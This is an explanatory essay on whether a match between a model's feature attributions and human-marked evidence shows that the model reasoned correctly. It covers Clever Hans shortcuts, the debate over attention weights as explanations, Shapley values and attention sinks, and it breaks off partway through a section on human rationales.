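# When attending to the right evidence does and does not show that a model reasoned correctly

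## What is being inferred when a model's evidence matches a human's?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining an AI model's output. An attribution scores each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a second of sound) by how much it contributed to the output. Showing the scores as colours over the input makes a heat map. Developers and auditors often compare this map with the evidence that a person marked for the same question, and when the two agree, they tend to conclude that the model reasoned correctly. Agreement alone does not justify that conclusion, because an attribution concerns which inputs the model used, while correct reasoning also depends on the computation, meaning how the model combined them.

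There are good reasons to check a model's evidence. In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that it was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name for models that get right answers from a cue unrelated to the task. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses very well on a standard photo collection. Its heat map was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a line of text crediting the photograph. Removing the tag markedly weakened the classifier's "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. Relying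 on the tag is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the usual data without the intended reasoning.

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the model. After the students saw which part of each picture drove the prediction, only three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

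In both cases, the map revealed the model's bad reasoning by highlighting the wrong thing. Attribution on the snow shows bad reasoning, but the claim that attribution on the animal shows good reasoning is separate and much weaker. A classifier could rely only on the animal and still answer "wolf" because the animal is grey.

### How to score an input

Suppose a passage gives the birth dates of two invented people, Anna Berg (3 May 1899) and Carl Lund (20 June 1903), and a model is asked which of them was born first. A model that reasons soundly finds both dates and picks the earlier one. Several methods can score how much each date contributed to the model's answer.

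Attention weights come from inside the model. Most language models are transformers, a design that goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and a transformer contains many attention heads, small units that move information between positions in the text. At each position a head forms a vector called a query, and it compares the query with another vector, a key, at every position it can draw on. The comparison is a dot product, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. A function called softmax then turns the results into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights, and the head's output is the sum of a third set of vectors, the values, each multiplied by its weight:

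$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A weight of 0.4 on "1899" therefore means that the head gave the vector stored at that position 40% of the weight in its mix. Researchers have long disputed whether it also means that the date mattered to the answer. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) is a reply to Jain and Wallace's earlier paper, *Attention is not Explanation*.

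Input gradients measure how fast the score for an answer rises or falls when an input number changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) computed them for a whole image with a single backward pass through the network. Because they describe only very small changes, they may not show how the score would change if a birth date were erased.

Masking, which means removing an input and recording what happens, is cruder and easier to understand. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li and colleagues erased words, parts of word vectors and hidden units, and measured the harm to the model's decision. They also looked for erasures that improved the decision, as a sign that the model had been relying on the wrong thing. If a model is certain of its answer when it has both birth dates and splits 50–50 when either is missing,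 masking Anna's date lowers the probability of the answer from 1 to 0.5, and so does masking Carl's. Each date therefore scores 0.5, and the scores add up to 1, although masking both dates together lowers the probability by only 0.5.

Shapley values remove this double counting. The recipe is to start with every input hidden, reveal them one at a time, note how much the output changes as each one appears, and average over all possible orders. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a general explanation method on it. Written out, the score of input $i$ is

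$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs already revealed, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only $S$ is visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. In the birth-date example, the first date revealed adds nothing and the second adds 0.5. Each date comes second in half the orders, so each scores 0.25, and the two scores sum to the 0.5 that the pair contributed. Lundberg and Lee showed that among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, this is the only one that meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when its contribution grows.

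The scores still depend on what replaces the hidden input. A date, for example, could be replaced with a blank, an average over the training data or another plausible date. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

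### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

A rationale is the part of an input that a person marked as the evidence for the correct answer. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had the person labelling each text also highlight the evidence for the label, so that a model could learn from fewer examples. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, later gathered seven datasets with rationales into one benchmark and proposed ways to score evidence match, the agreement between a model's attribution and the human rationale. For highlighted spans, they divide the overlap between the model's span and the human's by the total text the two spans cover, and count a match if the result is above one half. For attributions that give each word a graded score, they measure how well the scores rank the words people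 marked above the rest.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that two properties of an explanation should be kept separate. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the more convincing highlights accompany the right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. In their more worrying example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

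From this they rule out using human judgement of explanations or human-made gold labels to test faithfulness, since both bring in expectations of what the model *should* do. Evidence match therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that researchers commonly use it this way, and DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement with human rationales does not establish whether the model relied on them.

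Researchers are less strict in practice. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) use human rationales in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for networks that process graphs, as the ground truth for whether models are "right for the right reasons". A paragraph later, they warn that similarity to a human rationale does not guarantee that an explanation contains the model's own reasoning. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives this warning some support. It compares evidence match with a measure of how well researchers can recover the internal circuit behind a model's predictions, and finds no consistent relationship. Models of the RoBERTa family had some of the best evidence matches but often scored rather poorly on circuit recovery, while several BERT models showed the reverse.

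Faithfulness is itself hard to define and measure. Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. DeYoung and colleagues offer two measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are deleted, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the highlighted words are kept, and a small fall is good. Suppose a map highlights Anna's date but not Carl's. Deleting Anna's date reduces the model to chance, as deleting both dates would, so the map scores perfectly on comprehensiveness. Keeping only Anna's date also reduces the model to chance, so the map fails on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats such conflicts as a general problem and argues that the choice of measure is not neutral.

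### Four ways to answer the birth-date question

An evidence check has to distinguish the following cases. In each case, the human rationale is the two dates.

| What the model does | Answer | Where the attribution falls | Evidence match? | Sound reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds both dates, picks the earlier | Anna (right) | Both dates | Yes | Yes |
| Finds both dates, picks the later | Carl (wrong) | Both dates | Yes | No |
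| Picks the more famous name, which happens to be Anna's | Anna (right) | The names | No | No |
| Finds both dates, picks the earlier, but the map misses them | Anna (right) | Other words | No | Yes |

Checking whether the evidence matches correctly classifies the model that compares correctly and the model that goes by fame, but misclassifies the other two. A better attribution method would not fix the error for the model that picks the later date. If that model is certain when given both dates and undecided when given one or neither, the dates' Shapley values for the answer it gave are 0.25 each, the same as for the model that picks the earlier date.

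In this case, the wrong answer at least reveals the faulty reasoning. A model that compared only the days of the month would be harder to catch. It would answer "Anna", because the third comes before the twentieth, and its attribution would fall inside the dates that the person marked. Its answer and evidence would both be right, even though its method fails on about half of all pairs.

Language models sometimes answer comparison questions by choosing the more famous item. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked them for the lengths. They balanced the questions so that the more famous item was the right answer exactly half the time. The models were roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more famous one. The order of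 the two names had a larger effect, nearly doubling the chance of a right answer for one small model. For the smallest models, surface cues alone predicted the choice better than the model's own numbers did. These were open models of up to 32 billion parameters, working from memory with no passage to read, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to current systems. Every model also relied more on the numbers when it wrote out its reasoning first.

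### The premises behind the inference

To get from "the evidence matches" to "the model reasoned correctly", a person has to accept all of the following:

1. The attribution reports what the model used.
2. The human marks cover what correct reasoning needs.
3. Using those inputs means combining them correctly.

If the attribution does not show what the model used, a match may be an accident of the scoring method, and so may a mismatch, as in the last row of the table. Three questions test the premise that attributions are accurate: whether attention weights show which inputs a model used, whether a model that names the right sources has actually drawn on them, and whether a model can reason correctly while its evidence map looks wrong.

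The evidence that people mark is an imperfect standard for judging a model. DeYoung and colleagues point out that a rationale should be enough to support the answer but need not include all the evidence. If the passage gives Anna's birth date twice, an annotator may mark one mention while the model uses the other, and the model's score drops even though it used valid evidence. Human marks can also leave out something essential. A person asked to mark the evidence in the passage will highlight two dates but not the word "first" in the question, which determines the direction of the comparison.

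People most often leave unstated the premise that a model that uses the right inputs also combines them correctly. Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?*, challenged this premise with real questions such as "who was born first?" They argue that finding the dates cannot explain the answer, because the model still has to compare or subtract them, and they wrote separate questions for finding the dates and for reasoning about them. One model gave the exact date 94.6% of the time but correctly answered only 53.1% of yes-or-no questions about which of two dates came first, which is close to guessing. Training on such questions raised that to 100%, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar form of the question caused much of the early failure. A second model, after training, got 94.4% of subtractions right when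 the dates were bare years but scored only 36 out of 100 on full dates. The models are long out of date, but testing the two steps separately is still a good method.

Jacovi and Goldberg draw the same distinction from the developer's point of view. A model can go wrong because it focused on the wrong part of the input or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, and each fault needs a different repair. Even if the evidence matches a human's and faithfully reflects what the model used, the match rules out only the first fault. Four questions bear on whether a model that used the right evidence also combined it correctly: whether two models can use the same inputs and compute different things, why models find the right evidence and still answer wrongly, whether training a model to use the right evidence improves its reasoning, and which tests could show how a model used what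 it found.

### How far a match should move anyone

None of this makes a match worthless. It is evidence, and its strength depends on how often unsound reasoning produces a match as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of sound reasoning shows an evidence match and so does 70% of unsound reasoning. Someone who starts at 50% confidence that the reasoning behind an answer was sound, and then sees a match, should move to

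$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.7\times0.5}=\frac{0.45}{0.80}\approx 56\%$$

That is barely a change. A mismatch is more informative, because only 10% of sound reasoning shows one against 30% of unsound reasoning:

$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.3\times0.5}=\frac{0.05}{0.20}=25\%$$

This lopsidedness fits the husky and horse cases, where the maps earned their reputation by catching models out.

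This result depends mostly on the assumption that 70% of unsound reasoning also produces a match. If only 10% did, the same observation would raise the probability of sound reasoning from 50% to 90%. But a figure near 70% is plausible. *TRACE* (2026), a study of audio models, found that between 66.6% and 72.5% of wrong answers still rested on the relevant sound. The result also depends on how often sound reasoning produces a match. If the attribution method were so noisy that this figure fell from 90% to 70%, neither a match nor a mismatch would be evidence about whether the reasoning was sound.

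Additional matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model tends to apply the same procedure each time. If ten matches on ten questions were independent pieces of evidence about one model, they would raise the probability that it reasons correctly from 50% to about 92%. But the model that compares days of the month would match on all ten questions and on the next thousand.

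## Do attention weights show which inputs a model used?

Attention weights are an unreliable guide to which inputs a model used, because an input's effect on the answer depends on much more than its weight. They are still convenient as attributions, because the model already computes one for every input position. The dispute over their reliability began in 2019 and mostly concerned small text classifiers. Its arguments largely apply to current language models, but its numerical results do not.

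The typical classifier was a recurrent network, a design older than the transformer. It reads a text word by word and updates a vector called a hidden state at each word. The networks in this dispute usually read in both directions, so the hidden state at each word also carries information about the words around it. An attention layer then gives every hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted states and passes the sum to a final layer that outputs the answer.

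### Moving the attention without changing the answer

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and moving it to different words should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on 12 tasks, including judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about a passage.

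For the first check, they ranked the words in each text by attention weight, by input gradient and by leave-one-out score, found by masking one word at a time. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the tasks, the average τ ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 between attention and gradients, and from 0.08 to 0.49 between attention and leave-one-out scores. A τ of 0.3, which was fairly typical, means the two methods put about 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

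In one example from the second check, the model put most of its attention on the word "waste" in a negative film review and gave the review a score of 0.01, which means clearly negative. Jain and Wallace moved the attention to "was" without changing the rest of the model, and the score was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

They then searched systematically for attention that was as different as possible from the original but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). To measure the difference between two sets of weights, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

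$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(\alpha_1\,\|\,\bar\alpha)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(\alpha_2\,\|\,\bar\alpha),\qquad \bar\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{2}$$

Here $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the weights are identical and about 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. In many cases the search came close to that maximum. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classed as showing diabetes, where moving the attention did change the output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words, such as "diabetic", determine the model's output for those notes.

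Similar hidden states are one reason moving the attention can leave the decision unchanged. If the states at "waste" and "was" are nearly the same vector, any weighted average of them is nearly the same too. Mohankumar and colleagues found that hidden states in these networks are often very similar. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) reports that when Mohankumar and colleagues trained a network to keep its states more distinct, erasing the words with high attention changed the decision more easily.

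### Erasing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states, not whether each hidden state still represents its own word. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

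Attention weights carried some information. Erasing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random item did. But the difference was often tiny, even when the two items' weights differed by as much as 0.4. In models that attended to whole sentences, neither erasure changed the final decision in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset. Repetition probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough for the model to reach the same decision.

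To allow for repetition, Serrano and Smith erased items one at a time, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention weight usually needed fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by gradients with respect to the attention weights. In every model that mixed context into its hidden states, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In many cases, the decision changed only after they had erased all the heavily weighted items and many lightly weighted ones.

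When they removed the recurrent network and applied attention directly to word vectors, decisions changed after far fewer erasures, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the layers before the attention. A recurrent network spreads the information in one informative word across the hidden states of many others, so a weight on a position is no longer a weight on the word at that position.

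### The reply and its four tests

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance, but they object to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace picked new weights separately for every text and inserted them into a finished model. The model's attention layer had learned together with its other layers and might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the idea that an explanation must be the only one possible. In their view, attention provides *an* explanation, and finding another does not make it false.

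They proposed four tests and ran them on the same kind of recurrent classifier. The first replaces the learned attention with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many positive cases a model finds with how often its positive calls are right. The score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets because a model that does about as well without learned attention is a poor test of whether attention explains its predictions.

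For their second test, they trained eight models on each dataset, differing only in their random starting values, and measured how much attention varied between them. It varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot on hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis. This makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those notes.

The other two tests belong together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model, which they called an adversary, to give nearly the same outputs as the original while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

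$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $\hat y$ and $\alpha$ are the outputs and attention weights of the adversary ($a$) and the original ($b$), TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the attention apart. Because one set of parameters has to work for every text, this is much harder than choosing new weights text by text. They also took the attention weights from each model and built them, frozen, into a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network too. The F1 scores below are for adversaries trained with $\lambda=0.001$.

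| Dataset | Original model | Same model, equal weights | Adversary | Simple network with original's weights | Simple network with adversary's weights | Simple network, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.404 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.873 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.812 |
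| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.863 |

These results partly support both sides. On full film reviews, the adversary did as well as the original, although its attention was nearly as different as possible (an average divergence of 0.615). With a gentler setting, it also matched the original on diabetes notes, with an F1 of 0.775 and a divergence of 0.409. Models with very different attention can therefore reach the same answers, as Jain and Wallace had argued, although Wiegreffe and Pinter also show that this is harder than it seemed when weights were chosen separately for each text. But the original's weights helped the simple network on every dataset, and on both sets of film reviews the network did much worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Ordinary training evidently leads attention towards informative words.

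The simple network's success is limited evidence of faithfulness. It shows that the weights mark words that are useful for the task, but the original model may have based its answer on something else. The adversary for full film reviews, for example, classified them well while its attention favoured words that were little use to the simple network. This limits what an evidence match can show, because attention that favours informative words will tend to agree with human rationales whether or not the model depended on those words.

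Whether the alternative weights are a problem depends on what "explanation" means. If an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision, several can be acceptable at once, so the alternative weights are no objection. If it has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the adversarial weights should make researchers cautious. Attention to the right evidence can show that a model reasoned correctly only if attention is a faithful explanation. Researchers can also train a model to put little attention on inputs that it demonstrably relies on.

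### How far the findings reach

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature that followed these papers and finds that whether attention weights show which inputs a model used depends partly on the task. When a model classifies a single text, changing its attention weights usually has little effect. When it translates, or decides whether one sentence follows from another, changing the learned weights seriously harms performance, and the weights agree better with other measures of importance. Many of the negative results come from single-text classification, where models rely least on attention.

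*Order in the Court* (Neely et al., 2021) challenges the one finding that both sides had accepted, Jain and Wallace's low correlations between attention and other attribution methods. Neely and colleagues compared attention with five established attribution methods and found only slight agreement among any of them. If gradients and Shapley-style scores disagree with each other, their disagreement with attention does not show that attention is wrong. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion at all. This considerably weakens the evidence from the correlations but does not affect the alternative weights or the erasure results, since neither depends on treating another attribution method as the truth.

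### Weight times value

In a transformer, part of the gap between attention and influence is simple arithmetic. A long value vector with a small weight can add more to a head's output than a short one with a large weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$$

"Attention is Not Only a Weight" proposes measuring the length of the product, $\lVert\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of the attention weight alone. Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight on position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector from that position after the head's final linear transformation.

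Suppose a head processing the birth-date question puts a weight of 0.8 on a full stop and 0.2 on "1899". If the full stop's vector has length 0.1 and the date's has length 2, the full stop contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the date contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A heat map of the weights would make the full stop look four times as important as the date, although the date contributes five times as much to the output.

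Something like this happens in the transformer BERT. Earlier researchers had noticed that many of its heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the separator marker after each passage, even though changing the separator's weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through BERT and found that the vectors at these positions were usually short. For separators, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads with the largest weights tended to have the shortest vectors, and the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). Heads apparently attend to the separator when they have no useful information to add.

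They also used attention to identify which German word a translation model had translated into each English word. In the best layer, picking the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and picking the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. This is a real improvement, but the results were scored against alignments made by people, so the test measures evidence match rather than faithfulness.

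Length has its own blind spots. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may ignore a contribution altogether.

### Many sets of weights for one output

Different attention weights can give exactly the same output even when the value vectors are fixed. Suppose three positions hold the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give 0.1 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 2, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. The middle position gets 80% of the attention in the first case and 20% in the second, but this makes no difference to anything computed afterwards. Erasing the middle position and rescaling the remaining weights, as Serrano and Smith did, also gives 2 in both cases. Multiplying each weight by its value would not have predicted this, since the middle position contributes the most to the first sum.

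Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is the normal situation for long inputs. Let $d_s$ be the number of positions, $d_v$ the length of a head's value vectors, $A$ the matrix of attention weights and $T$ the matrix whose rows are the transformed value vectors, so that the head's output is $AT$. The argument has three steps:

1. The rank of $T$, meaning the number of its rows that are truly independent, is at most $d_v$. If there are more positions than that, some rows are combinations of others, and there are nonzero changes $\tilde A$ to the weights for which $\tilde A T=0$. Adding such a change leaves the output as it was.
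2. The new weights must still add up to 1 at each position, which removes at most one more degree of freedom. At least $d_s-d_v-1$ remain.
3. The new weights must not be negative. Softmax makes every original weight larger than zero, so a small enough change in any of the remaining directions is allowed.

In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so for a text of 128 positions, a head's weights can change in at least 63 independent directions without changing its output. Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect and called the remainder effective attention. Effective attention is identical to the raw weights for texts shorter than 64 positions and differs more from them as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, the large peak on separators disappears from effective attention, which fits what Kobayashi and colleagues found with a different method.

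Effective attention can include negative weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction whose weights stay positive and add up to 1. A more basic objection, similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about inserted weights, is that a head computes its weights from queries and keys, so they cannot take arbitrary values. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts an alternative set of weights only if the head could have computed it. This leaves fewer alternatives, but a large weight still does not necessarily mean a large influence, as the three-number example shows using the head's actual weights.

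### Why not use another method?

Bastings and Filippova thought researchers debating attention had overlooked an obvious alternative, saliency methods such as gradients and masking. People who consult attention weights usually want to know which input words mattered to a prediction, and they are usually developers, who need a faithful answer more than a convincing one. Researchers had already designed saliency methods to answer that question. These methods typically follow the whole path from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one point along the way, after the vectors for different words have begun to mix. Computing a gradient also takes little extra work, only one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

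Sensitivity is how much the output would change if an input changed, while saliency is how much the input contributed to the output. If a model's output is $3x$ and $x$ is currently 0, the gradient is 3, so the model is sensitive to $x$, but $x$ has contributed nothing to this output. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0, which is the better measure of contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a plain attention weight has the same flaw as a plain gradient, because both leave out the size of what they multiply.

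Gradients can also be close to zero when a model is already certain, even if the input in question is what made it certain. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient at $m$ points on a straight line from a neutral baseline $b$, such as a blank input, to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i}f\!\left(b+\frac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)\cdot(x_i-b_i)$$

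Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods have limits too. Deleting a word produces a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because the word mattered. Some methods also give unintuitive results. Bastings and Filippova further doubt that a score for each word can ever fully explain why a deep network made a prediction, which is a problem for every attribution method. Bibal and colleagues answer that attention would still be worth having as an explanation, because the model learns it anyway and no extra tool would be needed. This convenience is a good reason to try to make attention a more reliable explanation, but it doesn't show that attention is reliable now.

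### Attention in large language models

The question is harder to pose for a large language model because it has no single set of attention weights. Llama 3.2 with 3.2 billion parameters, one of the models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 28 layers with 24 query heads each, so there are 672 attention weights from the final position to "1899". Averaging them counts a head that decides the outcome the same as one that does nothing. In the upper layers, the vector at "1899" also contains information from other positions. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, a word's own contribution to the vector at its position shrinks with every layer, though it usually remains the largest single contribution.

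Combining attention weights across layers can help show which inputs a model used. Bibal and colleagues cite a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that raw attention weights are not Shapley values but that attention flow yields them. Attention flow traces attention through all the layers, like water through a network of pipes. But the proof is about how attention moves through the layers, so it does not by itself show how much each word affected the answer.

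The most conspicuous obstacle is the attention sink, a position that draws very large weights regardless of its meaning. It is often the first position in the text. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which goes back to Xiao and colleagues: softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere, and an early position that every later one can see is a convenient place. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), sinks persist even in strings of random tokens, the word pieces that a model reads. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, attention to the first token jumps at around the second layer, just as the vector entering the layer at that position becomes unusually long. (This is not the value vector that the head adds to its output.)

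Leaving the first position out of a heat map would not remove all the sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 families of models and found further sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers, attract less attention and last for varying numbers of layers. Sinks also differ in their causes. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and notes that other models lacking one or another of these components still have sinks. Similar patterns appear in models that process images, and *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) warns that sinks that look alike on a map can come from different computations.

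Removing sinks can severely damage models that write text one token at a time. The model may need a place to put unused attention, and in that sense it uses the sink, but a person looking for evidence about two birth dates would never mark it. A large weight can therefore reflect a position's role in the model's computation and be unrelated to the content of the text.

### Checking weights against interventions

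Attention sometimes tracks a model's behavior. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) reports tests in which ten open models read statements such as "I believe that X", where X was false, and then answered whether the speaker believed X. In all ten, attention from the final position to the false claim was higher when the model then answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The difference remained after correcting for the length of the claim. This correlation does not establish whether the attention caused the errors or merely accompanied them.

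In other cases, attention weights are nearly the same whether the model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. The share on the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These averages therefore do not show what decided the outcome. The paper calls attention weights a routing signal, meaning that they show where information could travel but not what the model did with it.

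The direct way to find out is to change or remove an input and compare the effect with its weight. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) does this for an unusual transformer in which each layer uses attention-like weights to choose among the outputs of earlier parts of the network. These weights apply to the model's own layers rather than to words, but the same logic holds. In one type of layer, removing the source with the largest average weight, 0.603, lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.25. Removing the original word vectors, which had less than half that weight, lowered the log-probability by 6.38. Removing another source, with weights of 0.085 to 0.099, had no detectable effect.

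*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the findings of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith helped move transformer researchers from observing attention to changing it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls interventions the gold standard for locating the parts of a model that matter. In an intervention, the researcher replaces a component's output with zero or an average (ablation), or with its output on a different input (patching), and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

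The main drawback is the number of runs required. Testing components one at a time takes a separate run for each, and components can interact, so a complete account would need every combination, or $2^n$ runs for $n$ components (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026). Even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, which makes about $2\times10^{43}$ combinations. Gradients give an approximation with much less computation, but according to the same paper it can be unreliable, so Bastings and Filippova's alternative needs checking as well.

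Interventions can also mislead. Researchers often switch off one attention head and treat a drop in performance as proof that the head was responsible for that performance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) concludes that they must first confirm that the code removes what it is supposed to remove. They also need a performance measure that can register small changes, because a model that is nearly always right may lose confidence without changing its answers. Finally, they must show, on data not used to choose the head, that switching it off has a larger effect than switching off comparable heads.

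Few of these newer studies treat a raw attention weight as sufficient evidence that an input mattered. Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness, which Bibal and colleagues listed as an open question in 2022, or how far to trust substitutes for intervention that need less compute. Attention weights are still useful for choosing where to intervene. If a head puts large weights on both birth dates, a researcher has a reason to block that head's access to one of them and see whether the model can still identify who was born first.

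## How good a standard is the evidence that people mark?

People usually mark good evidence, but they often leave some of it out, and their marks don't show how the evidence supports the answer. A model can therefore use valid evidence that nobody marked, or attend to the marked evidence and still reason from it incorrectly. How often this happens depends largely on the annotators' instructions and the kind of question they answer.

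### What annotators mark

Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the words in a film review that gave reasons to see or not see the film. They asked for enough phrases to make a convincing case and wrote in the guidelines, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." Annotators could also skim the plot summary. These instructions suited the goal of helping a classifier learn from fewer examples, but they did not produce a complete record of the evidence.

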